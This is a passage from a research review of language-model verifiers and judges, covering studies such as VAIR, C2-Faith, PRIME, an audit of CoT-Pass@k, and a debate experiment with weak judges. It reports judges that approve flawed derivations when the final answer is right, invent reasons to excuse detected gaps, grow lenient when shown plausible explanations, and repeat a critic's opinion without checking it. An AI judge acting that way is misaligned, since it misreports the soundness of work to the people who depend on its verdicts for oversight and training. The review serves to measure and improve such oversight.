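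The instructions were less clear about missing steps. The rubric mentions logical leaps, but none of the six examples shows one. People using this rubric did little better than chance on these items. They may have filled the gap without noticing it, or noticed it and decided it didn't matter, and their grades don't show which. Experts disagree about such cases too, and Henry's solution would pass under the rules of *The Answer Is Not the Argument*.

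Vague instructions can't be the whole explanation, though. Sun and colleagues also gave the open-weight models a shorter prompt with only two verdicts and an explicit instruction to fail any solution with logical gaps or leaps, even if its answer is right. The rates in the table appear to come from this prompt, and Qwen3-235B still caught only 37.5 percent of the missing steps.

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions to MATH problems and deleted between 10 and 70 percent of the middle steps from each. Human annotators had approved every step of the original solutions. The heaviest deletion removes six steps from a typical 13-step solution. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini then scored the remaining reasoning for completeness from 0 to 4. Even with 70 percent of the middle steps gone, the average score stayed around 3.

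This is harder to explain as a difference in taste, since hardly anyone would call a chain nearly complete when six of its 13 steps are missing. The size of the scoring error is less certain because GPT-4.1, one of the three models tested, also produced the reference scores, though it was given the original solution and the deleted steps to do so.

Models also have trouble spotting gaps in their own explanations. In one test from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, a model writes a correct answer with an explanation that lacks a key step, then rereads it and judges whether the explanation is incomplete. The prompt defines "incomplete". Across ten models, they said yes in only 46 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23 percent. Overall agreement was lower on this test than on the study's three other tests on explanations.

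Nobody confirmed that the explanations were incomplete, and the example in the prompt gives some reason for doubt. The question in the example is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the explanation for choosing 11 is that it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. The study treats this as incomplete because it doesn't rule out other divisors such as 5. But any whole number from 2 to 24 that isn't divisible by 2 or 3 is prime, so the explanation is sufficient. If the models imitated this example, some of their "no" replies were correct.

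All of this makes it very likely that models overlook or forgive gaps in reasoning. Whether that is a fault depends on what the verifier is for. A grader of student homework may want to let Henry's solution pass, while someone checking a long proof can't safely fill in missing steps for the author.

### False steps

Mittal and Arike also tested false steps, which leave less room for argument, using the same 450 solutions. A language model rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the step before, for example by reversing a comparison or swapping two quantities. Everything after the altered step, including the answer, stayed the same.

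They used the altered solutions in two ways. In one test, the judge saw the solution only up to the altered step and had to say whether that step followed. It couldn't match the final answer because it never saw it. In the other, it saw the whole solution and had to name the faulty step or report that there was none. Mittal and Arike ran both tests on the unaltered solutions as well, to measure false alarms:

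| Judge | Altered step rejected | Sound step rejected | Altered solution flagged | Sound solution flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

The judges saw each complete solution with its original answer, yet they reported errors in about half of the solutions that had none. This seems to contradict VAIR, but the difference probably lies in the task. Requiring a judge to name a faulty step tends to encourage it to find one, and a long solution offers many chances for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly rejected one sound step in ten and its mistakes were independent, it would find fault with about three quarters of sound 13-step solutions.

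The high detection rates also overstate how often the judges found the actual error. O4-mini flagged 94.2 percent of the altered solutions but identified the right step in only 68.0 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.1 identified it in 55.8 percent. In the remaining cases, the judge either missed the error or flagged a step that was fine. A test that records only the overall verdict, as VAIR does, would count flagging the wrong step as a success.

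These errors were also fairly easy to spot. The later steps still use the original values, so the altered step clashes with the steps after it as well as those before it. When a solver makes its own mistake, the next steps usually build on it, and the solution reads more smoothly.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used natural errors of this kind in *PRIME*. They gathered college-level problems from textbooks and university exams, had a range of reasoning models solve them, and asked 18 experts to give each solution two labels, one for the final answer and one for whether sound reasoning led to it. In one of their illustrations, a solver asked for the area of a circle with radius 2 gets the right answer, 4π, by using the formula for the circumference, 2πr, instead of πr².

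The benchmark has 2,530 solutions, and the verifiers see a reference answer along with each one. They don't need to solve anything, and they know for certain when the final answer is right. The question is whether they still read the derivation. Wang, Guo and colleagues report separate results for eight verifiers on the solutions with a right answer and a flawed derivation:

| Verifier | Accuracy on all solutions | Flawed-but-correct solutions rejected |
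|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| Tencent-Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 70.9% | 8.9% |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 74.3% | 9.1% |
| xVerify-9B-C | 72.0% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6% | 45.9% |

The accuracies in the middle column differ by at most 11 points, while the rates on the right differ by a factor of ten. Overall accuracy masks this difference, as one would expect when only a minority of solutions have flawed reasoning but a correct final answer. All eight rates on the right are consistent with a subset of 429 such solutions, about 17 percent of the benchmark. A verifier that judged every final answer perfectly but ignored the reasoning would then be right on the other 83 percent, a higher accuracy than any verifier in the table achieved.

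The first four verifiers in the table deserve some leniency because they ignore the derivation by design. Their developers built them mainly to decide whether an answer matches a reference, and Wang, Guo and colleagues ran them as intended. The other four are general models that were prompted to check each step.

The benchmark was also especially hard for GPT-OSS-120B, because Wang, Guo and colleagues had it judge every candidate solution eight times and kept only those on which its verdicts were split. It would probably catch more than 45.9 percent of the flawed derivations in an ordinary sample. Wang, Guo and colleagues also report that 16.98 percent of model responses reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning, but this figure is so close to the share within the benchmark that it probably describes the filtered set and not what models typically write.

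The strongest verifiers were Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 with extended reasoning, both at about 88 percent accuracy on all solutions. Neither has a separate score for flawed derivations. But a verifier that only matches answers cannot exceed 83 percent, so Gemini's 88.6 percent implies that it rejected at least a third of the flawed derivations. Extended reasoning helped most when the derivation counted. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy by 4 points in judging final answers and by 9 points in judging whole solutions.

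*PRIME* is more lenient than VAIR about gaps. Under its prompt, the verifier should presume a solution is correct, treat missing steps as an imperfection rather than an error, and accept an answer without any working. If the experts labelled to a similar standard, the low scores reflect real mistakes that the verifiers missed, so the objection about omitted steps doesn't apply.

### Outside mathematics

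VAIR and *C2-Faith* consist entirely of mathematics, and Sun and colleagues leave open how their result carries over to fields where validity is more ambiguous. *PRIME* reports separate results for mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. In all four, nearly every language model was worse at judging whole solutions than at judging final answers. The drop was largest in mathematics for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning lost 15 points in mathematics, about 9 in both physics and chemistry, and 5 in biology.

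The higher scores in biology could mean that verifiers follow arguments better there than in mathematics, or that the biology problems produce fewer right answers with bad derivations. Telling these explanations apart would require the number of flawed solutions with correct answers in each field. The science problems also all have a reference answer, which is the most important similarity to mathematics here.

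*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* uses questions on medicine, finance, professional work and general knowledge. In its test "Right for Wrong Reason", each model paired right answers with false explanations, then was asked whether the answer was right and the explanation wrong. On average, the models said yes in 79 percent of cases. GPT-4o always did, while GPT-5 did so only 47 percent of the time. When both the answer and the explanation were deliberately wrong, the average rose to 90 percent. One would expect this difference if a right answer makes a bad explanation look better.

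It's weak evidence, for two reasons. First, as with the incomplete explanations, no outsider checked the material. If GPT-5 rates its explanation as fine, it may have overlooked the flaw, or it may have failed to write a false explanation. Second, the consistent reply is always yes, even in the test with sound explanations, where the question changes to whether the answer and reasoning are both correct. A model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score, and the study lists this tendency as something its tests don't fully separate out.

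The study has separate results for medicine, based on 49 concepts such as asthma, bleeding risk and triage. Models recognised their own false explanations about 86 percent of the time, but their incomplete ones only about 44 percent of the time (both figures are converted back from the study's chance-corrected scores). Gaps seem to be harder to recognise here too. They can also be dangerous, since a common failure in triage is advice that is broadly right but leaves out when to seek urgent care.

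A model that scores high on these tests may still be unsafe. Models that were more consistent between writing and judging also tended to make more of the medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed in a separate dataset. This correlation covers only a handful of models, became much weaker without the test on incomplete explanations, and disappeared when the analysis compared concepts within the same model. It is still a reason not to choose a medical verifier by how consistent it is with itself.

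## Experiments that corrupt the reasoning and the answer separately

The wrong-answer controls in VAIR differ from its main items in both the reasoning and the answer, so they can't show which of the two a verifier responds to. Taşaltı and colleagues separated the two by taking solutions with correct answers and corrupting the reasoning in some copies and the final answer in others. They did this to audit CoT-Pass@k, in which a language model judge has to approve the reasoning behind each correct answer.

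### Pass@k and CoT-Pass@k

Both metrics start from n solutions that a model has written to the same problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k solutions drawn from these has the right final answer. If c of the n solutions do, then

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that all k draws miss. CoT-Pass@k uses the same formula but replaces c with d, the number of solutions that have the right answer and a chain that the judge approves. Suppose a model writes 64 solutions, 4 have the right answer, and the judge approves one of those. Pass@8 is then 42 percent and CoT-Pass@8 is 12.5 percent. At k = 64 both are 100 percent, because a single approved solution is enough.

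Wen and colleagues proposed the metric to settle a dispute about training with rewards for right answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) had found that a trained model beats its untrained base model at k = 1, but the base model overtakes it as k grows. They concluded that training only helps a model find solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's extra successes were guesses. On AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time.

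A language model can also reach the correct answer through a bad argument. In one example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B has to find a bound on the squared diagonal of rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. It assumes the rhombus is a square, then places the intersection of the diagonals on the hyperbola, although the problem puts it at the origin. It still arrives at 480, the correct answer.

Under CoT-Pass@k, the trained model scored higher than Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024. The difference was small on easier sets such as MATH-500 because the base model could solve most problems within a few attempts.

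### How Wen and colleagues checked their judge

The judge Wen and colleagues used was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They prompted it to go through the solution step by step, list any errors even if the final answer was correct, and end with yes or no. The model judged every chain three times. They then applied three separate rules, which accept a chain if at least one, at least two or all three verdicts are positive.

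The argument for repeated judging is that if the judge wrongly approves a chain with probability p each time, it will do so three times in a row with probability p³, or one in a thousand for p = 0.1. But this holds only if the mistakes are independent. A judge that tends to approve chains because their answers are right will make the same mistake each time, so voting won't help.

In the later, conference version of their paper, Wen and colleagues also describe checking verdicts by hand on some of the most difficult problems, where Pass@k was slightly above zero and CoT-Pass@k was exactly zero. The judge had rejected every solution with the right answer to these problems, so the inspection can reveal sound solutions that the judge rejected, but not flawed ones that it accepted. The published examples show the judge finding real errors, including two wrong entries in a determinant.

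They also report that for each difficult case they studied, at least one of the three rules gave the correct classification. This is easy to achieve, because whenever the three verdicts disagree, the "any" rule accepts the chain and the "all" rule rejects it, so one of them must be right.

According to Taşaltı and colleagues, the original study also cites its judge's agreement with larger open models as support for the judge. They point out that two judges that both go by the final answer will agree too.

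### 720 solutions in five versions

For the audit, Taşaltı and colleagues drew 720 solutions with right answers by Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small reasoning models from 2026. The solutions come in equal numbers from five benchmarks in three languages: AIME 2026 in English, Portuguese and Turkish, the first stage of the 2026 Turkish mathematics olympiad, and a collection of Portuguese high-school exam questions. They kept each original as a control and made four damaged copies of it:

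- **Number changed mid-chain.** The program replaces one number between 40 and 70 percent of the way through the solution. It never picks a number that occurs in the question or the answer.
- **Chain truncated.** It deletes the last quarter of the chain and puts the final answer back on a new line.
- **Final answer changed.** It replaces only the final answer and leaves the chain alone.
- **Wrong answer carried through.** It replaces the correct answer value with the same wrong number everywhere in the chain.

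Each wrong number differs from the original by one or two, has two digits swapped, or has one digit altered. Simple text replacement produced all the errors, so the results don't depend on whether a second language model corrupted the solutions correctly.

Three judges assessed all 3,600 versions three times each, using the original prompt with two small additions for the Turkish and Portuguese problems. One was Wen and colleagues' own judge, here called R1-distill. The others were Qwen3.6, with 35 billion parameters, and V4-Flash, a far larger model from DeepSeek. These are the shares that each judge accepted by majority:

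| Version | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-chain | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the chain removed | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer carried through the chain | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution had no detectable effect on any judge. The 95 percent intervals rule out an effect larger than 1.5 points in either direction for V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, and larger than 5 points for R1-distill. Under a stricter voting rule that required all three verdicts to be positive, Qwen3.6 accepted 81.2 percent of the unedited solutions and 81.0 percent of those with a changed number.

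The result held on all five benchmarks, and the translated AIME problems had about the same rates as the English ones. But this is weak evidence that the result holds for chains written in Turkish or Portuguese, because the two solvers reasoned mostly in English regardless of the problem's language.

### Which strategy the verdicts fit

The edits correspond to the solutions to 16/64 in the table of predicted verdicts. Changing a number or truncating the chain produces a case like (b), which only a step checker should reject. All three judges accepted most of the copies edited in these ways.

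Changing only the final answer gives a case like (c), which every strategy should reject. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 mostly did.

The copies with the wrong answer throughout, like (d), distinguish the two shortcuts. Qwen3.6 accepted 54 percent of them. If it relied only on solving the problem independently, it would have accepted about 34 percent, its rate for copies with only the last line changed. If it checked only for agreement, it would have accepted about 98 percent, its rate for the originals. V4-Flash accepted 25 percent, compared with predictions of 18 and 93 percent. For both models, the increase over the copies with only the last line changed is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.003 for V4-Flash, and far smaller for Qwen3.6).

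Agreement between the chain and the answer makes both judges more lenient. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that it dominates both judges' verdicts, but this seems too strong for V4-Flash. That judge still rejected three quarters of the consistent copies, and on the Turkish olympiad it accepted them less often than the copies with only the final answer changed.

These judges may have rejected the remaining consistent copies because they had solved the problem themselves, or because they noticed broken steps. Replacing the answer everywhere breaks many steps. For example, if 26 replaces the correct answer of 25, the line 12 + 13 = 25 becomes 12 + 13 = 26.

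Broken steps seem to have played a part, because both models accepted fewer of the consistent copies when the change was larger. Qwen3.6 accepted 71 percent when the wrong number was within 1 percent of the right one, and 26 percent when it was more than double. V4-Flash accepted 34 and 9 percent. A judge that compares a given answer with its own should reject small and large errors equally readily, and size did make little difference when only the final answer changed.

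Small answers complicate the comparison. A number like 3 appears throughout a solution for unrelated reasons, so replacing every 3 does more damage than replacing every 487. Small numbers are also easier to double. But this, too, would suggest that the verifier detects broken steps rather than solving the problem independently.

R1-distill's verdicts fit neither shortcut. It accepted 71 percent of the solutions with only the final answer changed, so it can't reliably have compared that answer with its own or with the chain. A step checker would also accept fewer of the consistent copies, but it wouldn't pass 92 percent of the chains with a changed number. R1-distill may be lenient and erratic. When it gave three verdicts on an unedited solution, they disagreed 22 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for V4-Flash and 2 percent for Qwen3.6.

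### Could the changed number be a harmless slip?

Reasoning models write very long chains, which tend to contain rough work, abandoned attempts and repeated checks. The median solution in the audit had between 12,000 and 24,000 tokens on the competition problems and 3,700 on the Portuguese exams. One altered number could easily be in a line that no later step uses, and Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check for this by hand. A careful reader might notice the number, take it for a typo and move on. The truncated copies have a similar problem, since the last quarter of a chain may only recheck an answer the solver has already found.

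Taşaltı and colleagues reply that this can't explain the results for the consistent wrong answers. Those copies contain strictly more bad mathematics than the ones with only the last line changed. A judge that forgave small errors and punished serious ones would therefore accept them less often, but V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted them more often.

That is a good argument that agreement sways these two judges, but it doesn't show whether they would also miss a serious mistake in the middle of a chain that ends in the right answer. It also doesn't apply to R1-distill, which did accept the more heavily damaged copies less often.

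They also argue that if their edits are too mild, the audit overstates how much the judges check. The opposite seems more likely, because a judge that reads every line and rightly accepts a harmless edit will look as if it hadn't read the chain.

Other experiments suggest that judges can do better under easier conditions. When given much shorter chains and asked for the faulty step, the judges tested by Mittal and Arike flagged most altered solutions but also raised many false alarms. Some verifiers also caught a fair proportion of the natural errors in *PRIME*. The audit's near-zero detection rate is therefore probably specific to small edits in very long chains. A more informative test would put a consequential mistake in the middle of a chain, carry it through the following steps, and restore the right answer only at the end.

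### A smaller gap on newer solvers

If a judge approves nearly every solution with a right answer, CoT-Pass@k is almost the same as Pass@k. Taşaltı and colleagues looked for this effect in two generations of solvers, with Qwen3.6 as the judge and 64 solutions per problem. The older solvers were Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the newer ones were small Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models.

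Averaged over four benchmarks, Pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by 19.7 points for the older solvers and by 4.1 points for the newer ones. For the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the gap was exactly zero on all four. Taşaltı and colleagues interpret this as the result they would expect from their audit, because CoT-Pass@64 adds little once solvers usually give right answers with chains that agree with them.

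But the gap could shrink even with a perfect judge, because newer solvers probably reason better. If fewer of their right answers rest on flawed reasoning, the judge has fewer to reject. Model size doesn't explain the change, since the older 32-billion-parameter model had about as large a gap as the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family.

The number of right answers per problem also matters. Let s be the share of a solver's right answers that come from sound chains. If a problem has c right answers among its 64 solutions and their chains are independent, the probability that none of them is sound is (1 − s)^c. If s is 0.1, a perfect judge would find no acceptable solution 81 percent of the time when a problem has two right answers, but only 1.5 percent of the time when it has 40. CoT-Pass@64 can therefore equal Pass@64 even when most of the reasoning is bad and the judge catches all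 of it.

This contributed to the shrinking gap. The older solvers usually had at most 8 right answers to a problem they solved at all, and in 80 of 116 such cases the judge approved none of them. The newer solvers usually had at least 33, and the judge approved none in only 1 of 287 cases.

That is only part of the explanation, though. On problems with only one or two right answers, the judge approved 23 percent of the older solvers' solutions and 66 percent of the newer ones'. The newer solvers' reasoning may be sounder, or it may just fit their answers better. To find out which, people would have to grade a sample of approved solutions from both generations. Taşaltı and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is observational and doesn't isolate a cause.

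The same data show that Qwen3.6 doesn't ignore the chain altogether. It rejected about 38 percent of the older solvers' solutions that had right answers. A competent judge that only compared answers would accept most of these solutions. Qwen3.6 may have been responding to gross errors, or to chains that don't lead to their answer.

Wen and colleagues' comparison depends on such rejections, since their base model also belongs to the older generation. Their conclusion that training improves reasoning could therefore still hold despite the audit. It would be doubtful if training made reasoning chains look more orderly without making them sounder, because the judge would then favour the trained model for the wrong reason.

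Token limits can also account for part of the reported gap. A judge that runs out of tokens gives no verdict, so a sound solution can go unapproved. On the newer solvers' solutions in thinking mode, the gap was 5.7 points with a Gemma 4 judge and 1.4 points with Qwen3.6. Counting the Gemma 4 judge's unfinished judgments as approvals removed 93 percent of its gap. The token limit explains at most that share, since some of those judgments would have ended in rejection.

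The solver's token limit affects Pass@k much more. When the limit was raised, the share of English AIME problems that two Qwen3.5 models solved at k = 64 rose from 40 percent to 96.7 percent, while the gap stayed at zero. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses such a metric publish how its judge responds to injected errors, and report the result alongside plain Pass@k under more than one token limit.

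### Showing the judge a chain at all

Another way to separate the reasoning from the answer is to keep the answer fixed and vary whether the judge sees the reasoning. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten judges decide whether an answer was correct, once from the answer alone and once with the solver's reasoning as well. The solver in their main experiment was Qwen3-8B, which correctly answered 23.2 percent of 500 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

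The table shows five of the judges. Tu and colleagues define one of their measures as the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts, but their figures only add up as shares of all answers, so they are converted here:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with chain | Right answers accepted, answer only | Right answers accepted, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
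| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

The chain made the weaker judges accept far more wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer wrong answers, which Tu and colleagues take as a sign that strong judges can use the chain as evidence. But both also accepted fewer right answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1, rather than Qwen3-8B, wrote the chains, even the strong judges became more likely to accept wrong answers.

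A chain can also make a judge look better than it is. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B got 94 percent of the problems right. It judged its own answers correctly 75.2 percent of the time without the chain and 94.6 percent with it. The score was higher with the chain because the model accepted 99 percent of all answers, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones. Without the chain, it accepted 12 of the wrong ones.

Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant facts into chains that otherwise read smoothly. Nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer, and false statements had a stronger effect. An irrelevant truth doesn't invalidate an argument, so the judges were probably responding partly to how well the chain reads.

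Explanations have a similar effect when the evidence is an image. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke false descriptions, and the proposed answer was wrong for 96 of them and right for 84.

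The judges rejected an average of 42.4 percent of wrong answers shown without an explanation, 29.7 percent of those shown with a short justification, and 28.6 percent of those shown with the reasoning chain that produced them. Deliberately persuasive arguments swayed the judges no more than plain justifications did. The rejection rate for right answers also fell, from 23.3 percent without an explanation to 12.6 percent with a justification and 11.7 percent with a chain.

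To find out whether explanations make judges less discerning or just more lenient, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. Let W be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, R the share of right answers that it rejects, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½[z(W) + z(R)].

A higher d′ means that the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A lower c means that it accepts answers more readily. On average, c fell by 0.39 with a justification and by 0.45 with a chain, while d′ showed no clear change, so the judges had become more lenient toward both right and wrong answers.

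The same calculation casts doubt on the strong judges' apparent improvement in the experiment by Tu and colleagues. With the chain, d′ falls from about 1.5 to 1.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from about 1.9 to 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These drops may be noise, since the set has only 116 right answers, but there is no sign that d′ improved. Both judges became stricter, which alone raises accuracy on a set where 77 percent of the answers are wrong.

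Cai and colleagues also tried explanations that gave the answer no support. Generic, contentless text made the judges slightly more inclined to reject. An explanation written for a different question made all 14 judges much more inclined to reject, and the rejection rate for right answers rose by 30.7 percentage points. The judges evidently detected that the explanation didn't fit. This resembles chain-answer agreement, in that the judges check whether the text supports the answer more than they check the text against the image.

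The two exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, which rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Gemini's verdicts depended little on the explanation's content, while Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Where the answer is stated

Corrupting a reasoning chain can give misleading results if it also corrupts the answer. Garcia (2026) showed this in *The Last Word Often Wins* for models that are given a problem with a finished chain and must produce the answer. Researchers often corrupt different parts of such a chain and use the loss of accuracy to measure how much each part matters. When Garcia corrupted the last third of chains for GSM8K problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 97 to 21 percent. Corrupting the first or middle third did not lower accuracy.

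The last third also contained a sentence stating the answer, which is why only the late steps appear to matter. After Garcia removed that sentence, corrupting the same part of the chain reduced accuracy only from 96 to 92 percent. On a separate set of problems whose chains never state the answer at the end, corrupting the early steps reduced accuracy the most.

Garcia then combined sound and corrupted reasoning with right and wrong answer lines. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-3B:

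| Reasoning | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted | 95% | 2% |

The answer line matters more than the reasoning. Garcia puts the effect of the reasoning at only 1 to 5 points for this model and an 8-billion-parameter one, but that range applies only when the answer line is right. When the answer line is wrong, sound reasoning raises this model's accuracy from 2 to 40 percent.

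The tendency to follow a wrong answer line also weakens in larger models. In a related test, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 followed it 63 percent of the time and the 7-billion version followed it every time, but the 32-billion version did so only 1 percent of the time.

None of these models was acting as a judge, and copying a stated answer is reasonable when a model is asked for the answer. The warning still applies to tests of verifiers, because if an edit near the end of a solution also changes the answer, a drop in acceptance doesn't show whether the verifier read the steps. Taşaltı and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the answer back after truncating the chain.

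Removing the answer can itself lower accuracy. In one version of the experiment, Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers, and its accuracy dropped to 6 percent even with uncorrupted reasoning. With a more neutral sentence it reached 27 percent, less than half of its score with the original answer line. Any test that hides or replaces the answer therefore needs a control with uncorrupted reasoning in the same format.

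## What verifiers write and represent while they judge

A verdict is only indirect evidence of how the verifier reached it. Most verifiers write a critique first, and researchers can read the critique to see whether the model solved the problem itself or checked the steps. With open-weight models, they can also examine the numbers the model computes as it reads, or change those numbers and see whether the verdict changes.

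### Prompts that tell the judge to solve first

If the prompt tells a verifier to solve the problem first, a critique that opens with the verifier's own solution is weak evidence of the model's habits. MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark in which language models grade chat assistants' answers, used a prompt of this kind. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests the instruction "You should independently solve the user question step-by-step first", after which the judge compares both assistants' answers with its own. This instruction is sensible when the assistants give different numbers, but when they give the same number, it can encourage the judge to stop there without checking the reasoning.

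Ye and colleagues count the effect of this instruction among 12 possible biases, because telling a judge to solve the problem may change which answer it prefers. Their list also includes "fallacy-oversight", an early name for the failure that VAIR measures, in which the judge ignores logical errors in the steps and looks only at the final result. In their example, two responses conclude that 3.8 is greater than 3.11, so a judge that compares only conclusions has no reason to prefer either. One response argues that 0.8 is greater than 0.11, while the other wrongly argues that 3.8 must be larger because it has fewer digits.

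The grading prompt for VAIR tells the verifier to go through the solution step by step, look for errors and gaps, and grade strictly on the validity of the reasoning. It doesn't tell the verifier to solve the problem, so any solving is spontaneous. The rubric does give the verifier some reason to solve it, because full marks require an accurate answer and, without an answer key, working out the answer is an obvious way to check the one given.

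### Sorting the critiques

Sun and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, give each critique two labels. One describes the verifier's workflow, which is either independent solving or step tracing. A step tracer follows the solution line by line and checks each step. The other label describes what the verifier does about the flaw:

- **Blind endorsement:** it misses the flaw completely.
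- **Forced rationalisation:** it notices something odd but invents a reason to accept it.
- **Strict rejection:** it identifies the flaw and marks the solution down.

DeepSeek-R1's critique of the solution about Henry's bike trip is an example of step tracing with forced rationalisation. The model checks the lines in order and finds that the solution never mentions the 15 miles. It then assumes the student used them "internally" to get from 40 to 25, calls the omission minor and awards a 3.

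Verifiers often solved the problem themselves when judging VAIR solutions, and they also did so in a substantial share of their critiques of wrong-answer controls. Their treatment of flaws differed far more between the two sets. They often endorsed or rationalised flaws in VAIR solutions, but not when the answer was wrong. Sun and colleagues call this answer confirmation bias, in which the verifier finds the right answer in the solution and then overlooks or excuses the flawed reasoning that led to it.

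The contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the answer, though, because the controls also contain a different kind of flaw, false arithmetic, which is hard to explain away whatever the answer is.

Verifiers also seem able to falsely accept a solution without first solving the problem themselves. In the critique of Henry's solution, for example, the verifier traced every step and still excused a gap. Sun and colleagues labelled 100 critiques by hand and found step tracing in 62 and independent solving in 38. They counted 65 strict rejections, 23 blind endorsements and 12 forced rationalisations.

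### How far to trust the labels

Haiku's labels matched the human labels on 73 of the 100 critiques for workflow and on 75 for the treatment of the flaw. Haiku correctly labelled 29 of the 38 independent solvers but also gave that label to 18 of the 62 step tracers, so it counted 47 independent solvers where people had found 38. The automatic labels therefore probably overstate how often verifiers solve the problem first. Two labellers who assigned the workflow labels at these rates would agree about half the time by chance.

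The definitions may be part of the problem. Haiku's instructions define an independent solver as one that matches the answers and then skims the student's steps. A verifier that solves the problem first and then checks every line, as a careful teacher might, fits neither workflow label.

The labels for how verifiers treat flaws can be just as hard to apply. In the main example of blind endorsement, GPT-5.4 recomputes every value in the solution about Jake's 52-hour show, describes the steps as somewhat scrambled, and concludes that this is not a real logical flaw. Because it clearly detected the scrambled order, forced rationalisation or just leniency would be a better label.

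For GPT-5.4 and the other closed models that hide their full reasoning, Haiku worked from a summary provided through the developer's interface. A summary can leave out a check the model did, or change the apparent order of solving and checking.

Even a complete record may not show what caused the verdict. A model can reach a verdict early and write the argument for it afterwards, so Sun and colleagues don't treat the critiques as conclusive.

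### Judges that stop checking when they hear a critic

The amount of checking in a written verdict can also depend on whether another model has already given its opinion. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model, the proposer, solved programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In some conditions the proposer defended its answer, and in others a critic also said whether it agreed and why.

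Elasky and colleagues reviewed the verdicts with a questionnaire. It asks whether the judge ran its own derivation, whether it cited what the participants had said, and whether it constructed an explanation for accepting a wrong answer. These questions roughly separate verification from shortcuts and rationalisation. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge verified:

| Judge | Task | Answer only | Answer and defence | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
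|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | code | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-oss-20B | code | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | code | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The top three judges nearly always verified, and their verdicts improved when a critic took part. GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B verified much less after hearing a critic, and their verdicts didn't improve. Elasky and colleagues conclude that these two judges summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony instead of checking it. The rates for code come from about 20 transcripts for each type of verdict, which is enough to establish a drop from 82 to 31 percent but not a difference between 61 and 67 percent.

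GPT-oss-20B's score barely changed even though it did far less checking. Its written derivations may never have contributed much to its verdicts. Alternatively, following the critic may have worked as well as checking, since the critics in these two pairings were no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In both pairings, the critic had no advantage and the judge did little checking, so the experiment can't show which of these kept debate from helping.

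A judge that derives the result itself counts as verifying here, while Sun and colleagues might class it as an independent solver and see that as a risk. Each view suits its own tasks. Whether a program passes its tests or a grid matches the target has a definite answer, so an independent derivation is a proper check of the answer, though not of somebody else's reasoning.

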